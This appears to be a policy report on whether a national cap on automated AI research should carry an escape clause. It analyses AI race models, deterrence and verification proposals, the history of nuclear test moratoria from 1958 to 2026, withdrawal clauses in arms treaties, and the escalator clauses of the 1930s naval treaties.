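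Whether the pause holds depends mostly on how dangerous racing is. The two economists compare the extra profit growth from racing with the yearly risk of a disaster that would end all profits. Suppose racing together raises profits by 6% a year and safety research moves at a third of full speed. Firms that keep pace with safety research give up four percentage points of growth, so tied firms do better by pacing together if racing carries an effective risk above 4% a year. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each side expects of the other, and at high levels only pacing is stable. The firms they model care only about profit, so governments that also count the deaths and damage from a disaster should find pacing easier to sustain. Pacing becomes harder if each side can hide its newest capabilities for a while,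 because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Knowing more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took the fewest risks when nobody knew anyone's skill, including their own. With two teams at maximum enmity, and differences in skill up to twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both teams' skill.

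Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this model, so that the better-placed state does not always win. In their version, public information is worse than private information only when small advantages nearly settle the race. Otherwise it is better, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. They use the missile race of the 1950s to show the harm ignorance can do. The US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own in a hurry. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four missiles to their 40, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. An escape clause triggered by a similar estimate would have lifted a restriction in response to a rival that was behind.

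### The security dilemma

The missile race is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Those states respond, and everyone may end up worse off. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared two games to explain when this happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect. In the stag hunt, each side most wants mutual cooperation and defects only out of fear that the other will.

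Advocates of an AI race tend to describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest because it raises the risks to that country and makes its rival more likely to race too. If they are right, the situation is closer to a stag hunt. The invented example above could be either game, depending on D and on how Country B would respond to restraint.

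The options an analyst chooses to compare can determine the answer. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might build. An official who asks only whether to release the cap or let the rival win similarly leaves out the option of both countries holding back.

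Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated for a while has time to see what its rival does before responding. He gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Today's dispute over Chinese AI closely resembles that one. If Jervis is right, a country could keep its restriction for longer by making itself less vulnerable to a rival's progress.

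### Responses other than release

Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are meant to preserve the lead. IFP wants the United States to tighten controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment, close gaps in the chip rules, and track where American chips are sold. In the example, effective controls would lower Country B's chance of dominance from 50% towards 15% without adding any dangerous research in Country A. They might also slow Country B's risky work.

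Ding objects that controls push China to build its own advanced chip industry and to rearrange supply chains so that future controls have less effect. He also expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation on AI safety, especially if a future agreement depends on verification devices inside the chips. These drawbacks grow over time, while the benefit comes early, so controls suit a cap meant to last one year better than one meant to last ten.

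Protecting model weights, a model's trained parameters, stops a rival from closing the gap by stealing them. IFP recommends common security guidelines, which agencies would first try out in a government facility. It also recommends helping companies defend against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Better security costs money and is somewhat less convenient, but it doesn't add to the chance of disaster.

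Security may not keep out a determined state. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that spies could bribe or coerce employees, break in through networking software or plant spyware in the hardware supply chain. They expect any country that went ahead at full speed to leak its secrets, which would let its rival catch up. Lifting the cap would also be less valuable to Country A, because Country B would obtain much of what Country A's companies discovered afterward.

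Defensive research makes a disaster less harmful whoever causes it. IFP proposes more work on cybersecurity and biosecurity, which a country could do while a cap is in force. It acknowledges that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, because nobody can develop or deploy defences quickly enough.

Research that makes the technology itself safer can also raise the total risk of disaster. In one run of the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard did not use its most powerful version while each use carried a 17% to 20% chance of disaster. Once that chance fell below about 17%, the laggard used it, and the total risk rose. Larger safety improvements reduced the total risk, and the problem was smaller between bitter rivals, who were already willing to use their most dangerous versions.

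A verified agreement would deal with both dangers, because neither country would race. Choussat and Khoja propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. The inspectors could check which jobs use the most computing power and whether AI systems are running research by themselves. To find hidden projects, both governments would compare chip producers' sales records with declared data centres, satellite images and electricity use. Scher and colleagues would instead set numerical limits, banning training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitoring those above 10^22, and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power.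 That restriction would cover much of automated AI research.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian control. On leaks, Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets, and they cite more than two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. But deciding whether an experiment advances AI capabilities takes more judgement than counting warheads, and two suspicious governments would often disagree. An agreement also needs Country B's consent, so it can't restrain a rival that refuses to talk. Even if China agreed, Scher and colleagues think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the United States and China enforced the limits worldwide.

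A country can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects without the rival's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or the corruption of a model and escalate to destroying data centres. A country that restricts its own research could therefore hold back a rival without doing dangerous research itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the proposal includes limits on AI development at home. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that governments will threaten sabotage anyway, and that the task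 is to make the threats stabilizing.

MIRI points out that deterrence works only if the dangerous stage of progress is visible to rivals and an attack at that stage would actually prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also raises the problem of visibility. Automated research makes both conditions harder to meet, because progress could come from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. A mistaken or excessive attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start a war.

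Country A could face sabotage too if Country B's government believed in this kind of deterrence and saw the end of Country A's cap as a bid for dominance. The risk would be greatest if Country A's companies had kept their staff, chips and unfinished projects ready for the cap to end.

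## What happened when nuclear test bans depended on rivals?

Four times between 1958 and 1992, nuclear powers stopped some or all of their test explosions on terms that let them resume if others did not hold back. Weapons scientists test bombs to try new designs and check that old ones still work, so a country that stops while a rival continues may lose ground, as Country A may under its cap. In each case restraint came first and rivals then chose how to respond, so these halts are the best available record of how release conditions turn out.

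### The informal halt of 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when test-ban talks would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Britain joined him. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower announced that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that he would continue the suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

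The halt rested on separate announcements by the three governments, with no treaty or inspectors. The American announcement covered a limited period. On December 29, 1959, two days before that period ran out, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. The halt lasted another 20 months on those terms.

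France, which had made no promise to stop testing, tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that a member of the Western alliance was improving its weapons while the three original powers refrained from testing. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and Western threats over Berlin. It carried out its first test two days later and dozens more that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

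The French tests do not explain the timing of the Soviet announcement well. The Soviet Union had tolerated them for 18 months, whereas East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall only 17 days before the announcement. A test series of that size also takes months to prepare, so Soviet weapons teams must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States conducted a small underground test on September 15 but did not begin a full atmospheric series until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. A country under an AI cap could similarly prepare for the cap's end, which would put it months ahead of a rival that had really stopped.

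### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. The three governments signed it on August 5. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The pledge helped, but the treaty also avoided the dispute over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept, which had blocked a complete ban for years. Atmospheric explosions scatter radioactive debris that other countries' aircraft can collect, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. Both could still test underground, and they did. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counts 928 American tests at the Nevada site, of which only 100 were atmospheric.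 Most of the others came after 1963. The ban reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow warhead development very much.

China tested in the atmosphere in 1964 and France resumed atmospheric tests in 1966, neither having signed the treaty. Under the wording of Kennedy's pledge, either country's tests would have freed the United States to do the same. But the treaty had replaced the pledge by then, and it bound its members whatever non-members did, unless they formally withdrew from it. The United States did not withdraw, and it kept its tests underground.

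### Gorbachev's one-sided halt, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped testing too. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviets had just finished a busy run of tests and that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

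The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt of almost 19 months, so Gorbachev could have resumed testing at any time, but he extended the halt several times. In April 1986 his government declared that an American test had released it from its pledge, then extended the halt again after the Chernobyl disaster. That December it announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union resumed on February 26.

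Gorbachev's threat to resume testing did not stop the American tests, because the Reagan administration preferred that both sides test rather than neither. His restraint did bring other gains. In 1986 Soviet authorities let American scientists working with a private environmental group install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the old argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its own soil. Official talks on testing began in late 1987 and led to stricter checks on compliance with an existing treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

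### The American law of 1992

In 1992 Congress wrote a release condition into law. The moment was favourable because other nuclear powers had paused testing. Gorbachev had announced another one-year halt in October 1991, Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union dissolved, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached the condition to an energy and water spending bill as part of an amendment limiting tests. President George H. W. Bush disliked the limits but signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, on October 2, 1992. The last American nuclear test had taken place nine days earlier.

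The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment stopped all US nuclear tests until July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 over the next three years, with no more than five a year and nearly all to check the safety of warheads. Britain, which used the Nevada site, could conduct one of these tests each year. After September 30, 1996, the United States could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition "is lifted".

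President Clinton used none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt and warned that if another country tested, he would have the Energy Department prepare to test and he would ask Congress for approval. China tested that October, and Clinton ordered the preparations but then extended the halt again. France carried out its last tests in early 1996 and China in July, both before the date from which a foreign test could lift the US ban.

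Congress has moved the key sentence within federal law without changing it. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the sentence moved from the 1992 spending act into the main body of nuclear-weapons law in 2003, as section 2530 of title 50. In 2013 Congress added a second subsection, which bars spending on the capability to test in the atmosphere and has no escape clause. In December 2025 Congress repealed section 2530 and enacted the same two provisions as section 6121 of title 10. Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* reproduces this current text.

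The 1992 sentence has only two of the five parts that a workable clause needs, a trigger and a release. Congress did not specify what evidence would count, who would decide whether the trigger had been met, or how the ban could be restored. The trigger covers a test by any foreign state, friend or enemy, whether it has a large arsenal or a first crude device. The release lifts the entire ban, so a single Indian test would free the United States to test any warhead underground, at any size its treaties allowed.

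Congress also left "nuclear test" undefined, which led to a dispute within three years. In the summer of 1995 a defence bill contained $50 million for hydronuclear experiments, which set off a chain reaction in a bomb's core but release very little nuclear energy. The Congressional Record (1995) for August 4 shows Exon and Hatfield, who had helped write the amendment, moving to strike the money. Exon called it funding to "resume nuclear weapons testing". Their opponents disagreed. That year the Clinton administration settled on a zero-yield standard, under which any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction counts as a test. The Defense Department had wanted a treaty that allowed explosions of up to 500 tons.

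### Why no American test followed

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, just over 19 months after the US legal ban took effect, and Pakistan followed the same month. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. Each country's tests met the condition for lifting the ban, yet the United States has not tested since 1992. Every president since has continued the halt as a policy he could reverse. *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats a president's legal power to order a test as settled.

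India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 gave Washington no military reason to test in response. They provided no evidence about whether American warheads worked, and both countries remained far behind the United States in nuclear capability. The Clinton administration also tried to talk Pakistan out of answering India's tests, and it imposed sanctions on both countries. An American test would have undermined those efforts.

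The United States had meanwhile found another way to do most of what explosive tests did. Since 1993 its weapons laboratories have run the stockpile stewardship programme, which combines data from the country's 1,054 past tests with supercomputer simulations and subcritical experiments. Subcritical experiments use high explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of them between 1992 and August 2025. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that they see no scientific, technical or military need for explosive tests.

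The United States added a further obstacle to resuming tests when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Eight of them have not, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The United States is one of the eight, since the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Rusten argues that states that have signed still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's purpose. A president could have ended that duty by renouncing the signature, but none did.

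American officials could also see that China would gain more from a new round of tests. China has announced only 45, so each additional test would teach its scientists far more than another American test would teach Americans. The 1992 law therefore released the United States from a halt that favoured the United States. Country A would be in a different position if its rival was still improving its AI, because a capped AI industry would lose ground every month, whereas American warheads did not fall behind in 1998 for lack of testing.

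Lack of readiness is the weakest of the usual explanations for why the United States has not resumed testing. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and it has not funded readiness as a separate programme since 2010. A delay of that length could have pushed an American response to India's 1998 tests into 2000 or 2001, but it can't explain the next quarter-century without a test. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 Energy Department report that a small test staged for political reasons could take only six to ten months. The Congressional Research Service says that environmental and safety rules cause more of the delay than engineering does, and that a president could waive them by declaring a national emergency.

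No nuclear tests followed the release, but that may offer little reassurance to supporters of an AI escape clause. Only the government tests nuclear weapons, and each test needs a president's order, money and a prepared tunnel. Lifting a cap on automated AI research would free several competing companies at once, with the staff and chips already in place. They could start without waiting for anyone else to decide, and a company that hesitated would expect its competitors to go ahead.

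The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding that missing decision to the nuclear law. Before each test, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, would have to certify publicly that simulation could not achieve the same result and that the purpose was important enough to end the moratorium. The law would still require a foreign test first, but that alone would no longer be enough to allow an American one.

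### Trump's order and the alleged Chinese test

The law has gone unused for so long that it has hardly come up in the renewed argument over testing. On October 29, 2025, days after Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, President Trump posted that he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had tested delivery vehicles, and neither trial involved a nuclear explosion. Within days the energy secretary said the American tests would not involve one either. President Putin still told his military to draw up options for resuming nuclear tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did so first.

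On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave a different reason for the order. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and had been preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China of hiding its work by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its test-ban commitments. Chinese officials called the charge completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

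The public evidence is one faint signal. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on February 17 that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at the Lop Nur test site, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation set up to monitor the test-ban treaty, concluded that the data could not establish a cause. The organisation's network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size at which it can reliably identify nuclear explosions, about 500 tons of TNT. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such cases, but only once it is in force.

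The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR reached a similar view from its own analysis. The balance of wave types was consistent with an explosion, but some earthquakes produce the same pattern, and only one good station had recorded the event. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the evidence was not strong or conclusive (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

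Even if China did test, nobody outside the governments concerned can tell how much it learned. Yeaw estimated the explosion at about 10 tons, assuming the device sat in solid rock with no cavity to muffle it. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study that found a cavity in rock can cut the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been anywhere from 10 to about 400 tons. According to the same study, tests above 100 tons could help a country improve its warhead designs, while an experiment that barely started a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and for checking simpler weapons. The seismic record is consistent with both kinds of test.

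People who believe the charge rely on more than seismology. Christopher Ford, who held senior arms-control posts at the State Department in Trump's first term, finds it "highly credible". In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), Ford notes that American officials claimed to know about preparations as well as a signal, which suggests secret intelligence. He also recalls that the State Department had already objected to heavy activity at Lop Nur, and to China blocking data from its monitoring stations, in a report drafted before June 2020. However, Ford worked closely with both officials who made the accusation, and he cannot disclose the classified material he has seen. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether he had further intelligence.

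Another complaint is that such accusations do damage whether or not they are true. Before the February speech, Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association called American claims about very small Russian and Chinese tests "unsubstantiated and highly debatable" (quoted in Asia Times, 2026). The same article reports the analyst Horschig's warning that governments that tie their own policy to others' alleged violations weaken the taboo on testing and invite their rivals to respond in kind.

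Ford argues for small American tests that match those he thinks Russia and China have carried out, because the alternative is to hold back while adversaries learn. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, goes further and argues that decades of covert testing by both countries more than justify Trump's order. Rusten replies that the United States would lose its advantage in data if testing resumed. She thinks China is very unlikely to break the taboo openly while Washington and Moscow respect it. If China responded to small American tests with larger ones, matching would leave the United States worse off than tolerating some cheating, and Ford does not address that possibility.

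Yeaw's definition of "equal basis" resembles an escape clause, though nobody has enacted it. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that he said the phrase "presumes a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard. He ruled out a return to giant explosions in the atmosphere and gave no date, leaving the decision to Trump. His definition limits the American response to what rivals have done, while the 1992 law sets no such limit. But it also makes American conduct depend on events that only the American government claims to have seen. The legal ban would not have protected against a mistaken accusation, because India's test had already lifted it.

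### The position in late 2026

The two governments have since moved the argument into private talks. In April, Yeaw announced that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on first steps, including on nuclear testing (Arms Control Today, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). In September, the Wall Street Journal reported quiet talks about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). Chinese officials again denied testing. The two sides were discussing ways to reduce risks and verify conduct but had not begun to negotiate an arms-control agreement, according to a summary by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva (*WSJ*).

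American scientists have also been trying to get better at spotting hidden tests. On September 30, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the technique that China allegedly used.

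A week later, news outlets reported that the countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. The talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits, though CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) traces the idea to Chinese officials. A Chinese-language report from the Russian state agency Sputnik, *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), adds that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to the test sites, and that Beijing still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. According to Newsday, Yeaw had complained earlier in the year that China would not allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

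As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Site visits might reduce suspicion, but a visitor to a tunnel cannot tell what happened there six years earlier. Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers develop common instruments to measure the neutrons from an experiment, which would show whether a chain reaction had taken place. Taking these measurements would require consent from China at Lop Nur and from the United States and Russia at their own sites.

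## What do withdrawal clauses in arms treaties show?

Since 1963, most major arms treaties have included a supreme-interests clause, which lets a member leave if it decides that events threaten its highest interests. Like an escape clause in AI research restrictions, it frees a state from its obligations when circumstances change, but each state judges the circumstances for itself, and the only remedy is to leave the whole treaty. Under naval treaties of the 1930s, by contrast, members could exceed particular limits by a stated amount if an outsider built bigger ships, while keeping the rest of the agreement.

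### The supreme-interests clause

The wording of these clauses comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and negotiators have copied it since with small changes. A typical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Article XV lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter" of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The two governments used the same wording in their Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

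Each party decides for itself whether the supreme-interests test is met, so no court or other party can overrule it. The treaties differ mainly in how much notice and explanation a departing state must give. The landmine convention has no supreme-interests test but requires the fullest explanation.

| Treaty | Notice | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, Article IV (1963) | Three months | None |
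| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X (1968) | Three months | A statement of the extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty, Article XV (1972) | Six months | A statement of the extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI (1993) | 90 days | A statement of the extraordinary events |
| Landmine convention, Article 20 (1997) | Six months | A full explanation of the reasons |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the statement also goes to the UN Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions.

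Most treaties outside arms control let a state leave without giving a reason, according to Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005). Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in those years. Many exits were routine, such as dropping an outdated labour convention or replacing an agreement with its revised version. The totals are therefore a poor guide to arms treaties, which states seldom leave, and no state has withdrawn from the 1963 test ban.

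Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. States will promise more if they can leave when the bargain turns out badly, but their partners will rely on those promises less. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who studied a random sample of international agreements, found that states tend to give an agreement a fixed term when they are unsure how its benefits will be divided. Country A could likewise give its cap an expiry date, which would not require any finding about Country B.

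A state that withdraws from a treaty must also usually withdraw from all of it. Helfer cites the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows partial withdrawal only if the treaty's text or the other parties permit it. A supreme-interests clause thus releases a state from the whole treaty even when release from a small part would be enough to meet the danger.

### How states have used their exits

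North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had demanded special inspections of two suspected nuclear waste sites. American diplomats negotiated during the three-month notice period, and on June 11, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. On January 10, 2003, North Korea lifted the suspension and claimed that it would be out of the treaty the next day because only one day of the old notice remained. Other members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid.

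The notice period thus helped in 1993, when North Korea was willing to bargain, but failed in 2003, when it wasn't. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Scher and colleagues treat the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but they concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

The United States left the ABM Treaty over threats from countries that had never joined it. President George W. Bush gave notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on December 13, 2001, effective June 13, 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The notice cited states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles. Washington did not accuse Russia of cheating. *The United States' Withdrawal From the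 ABM Treaty* (2002) quotes Bush's earlier argument that no treaty that "prevents us from addressing today's threat" served American interests.

By the end of 2017 the United States had installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had allowed 100, but only at a single site, and had banned any defence of the whole country. A limited exception could have covered this small system, but Russia had refused to amend the treaty. Withdrawal also removed the bans on sea-based and space-based defences. The day after the United States withdrew, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force.

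The United States withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty over the conduct of both Russia, a member, and China, which had never joined. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he also complained about China, which had built a large force of such missiles. An American admiral had told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. The formal notice of withdrawal, in February 2019, was based on the Russian violation.

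The United States' withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect on August 2, 2019. The country flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later, so its preparations must have begun during the notice period. President Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. This promise had its own release condition, but NATO said Russia had already deployed the missile that the treaty banned. Russia ended its promise in August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

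The landmine convention is the clearest recent case of states giving up a restriction because of a state outside the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, and their exits took effect between December 27, 2025 and February 20, 2026. All five cited the military threat from Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine. Russia was already outside the convention when each of them joined, and they left only after their fear of invasion grew. A clause triggered by Russia's continued use of mines would therefore have freed them from the start.

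The convention's terms may also have encouraged them to leave early. A member that is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out must stay in until the war ends. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for. An AI law that barred a government from lifting its cap during a crisis would similarly push a worried government to lift it before the crisis began.

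### The naval escalator clauses

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers limited the size, guns and numbers of their warships. In the London treaty of 1930, only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 dealt with this worry. Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers and official papers, reproduces the article in full.

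The escalator clause, as it was known, let a party exceed its limits if it judged that new naval construction by a country outside the treaty materially affected its national security. The party had to tell the others exactly how much more tonnage it needed, in which types of ship, and why. It could then make that increase, and each of the others could make a proportionate one in the same types. If Britain raised its destroyer tonnage by a tenth, the United States and Japan could each raise theirs by a tenth, and every other limit stayed in place.

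Britain invoked the naval treaty's escape clause on July 15, 1936, because Germany was building a navy in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. Time reported that the prime minister had "torn up the limitations on British naval building", which was an overstatement. Documents in the Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* show that Britain, the United States and Japan all used the naval treaty to keep extra tonnage. The limits were due to expire at the end of that year anyway.

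Japan had meanwhile walked out of talks on a replacement, and the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it in March 1936. The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons and included two different escape clauses (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

The clause on guns worked automatically, so nobody had to judge a threat or prove a violation. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted that limit by April 1, 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. By early 1937, according to a State Department telegram in the Office of the Historian's collection, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships. British diplomats were to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only power opposed. Japan refused the 14-inch limit, and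 it rose to 16 inches.

The automatic rule favoured whoever could wait. The United States had designed its next battleships to take either size of gun, and it fitted them with 16-inch guns. Britain, in a hurry to rearm, had already begun its new class with 14-inch guns and could not change them without a long delay. Country A's most cautious companies could face the same problem if they reorganized their work around a cap that then disappeared.

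Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A member could then depart from the limits, but only as far as it thought its national security required. It had to state precisely what it planned and why, and consult the other members to try to keep any departure to a minimum. After three months it could go ahead, though it still had to give the others details of each ship before construction began. Another article barred members from treating one another's permitted shipbuilding as a reason to change their own programmes.

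### How the battleship limit rose

In 1936, foreign naval attachés thought Japan might build 50,000-ton battleships, and the British believed it was testing 18-inch guns, according to a telegram also in the Office of the Historian's collection. In February 1938, Britain, the United States and France asked Tokyo about its plans. The British note set a deadline of February 20, according to Papers Past's *Text of Notes*. Japan replied on February 12 that it would not supply the information or give assurances, and it declined to consult on future limits, as Hansard (1938), the British parliamentary record, shows.

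The request may have made matters worse. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that Japanese naval circles considered the request an affront that had hardened their more moderate officials, while officials in Washington took Japan's reply as a challenge to an unlimited building race. Japanese naval circles defended the secrecy by saying that a weaker navy needs it. A country behind in AI could give the same reason for hiding its research, whether or not it was breaking any limit.

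The Americans doubted that the trigger had occurred. In another telegram published by the Office of the Historian, they told the British in March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had authorized or built an oversized ship. They thought Article 26, which dealt with other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer. But that article allowed changes only to a year's building programme, not to the size of ships. They eventually accepted Article 25 and proposed to give Japan's refusal as the reason.

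Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* the previous November. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. If the members had waited for proof, they would have kept their own limits while Japan built a ship almost twice the permitted size. They inferred correctly from Japan's secrecy, but the US Air Force made a similar inference about Soviet missiles two decades later and was wrong.

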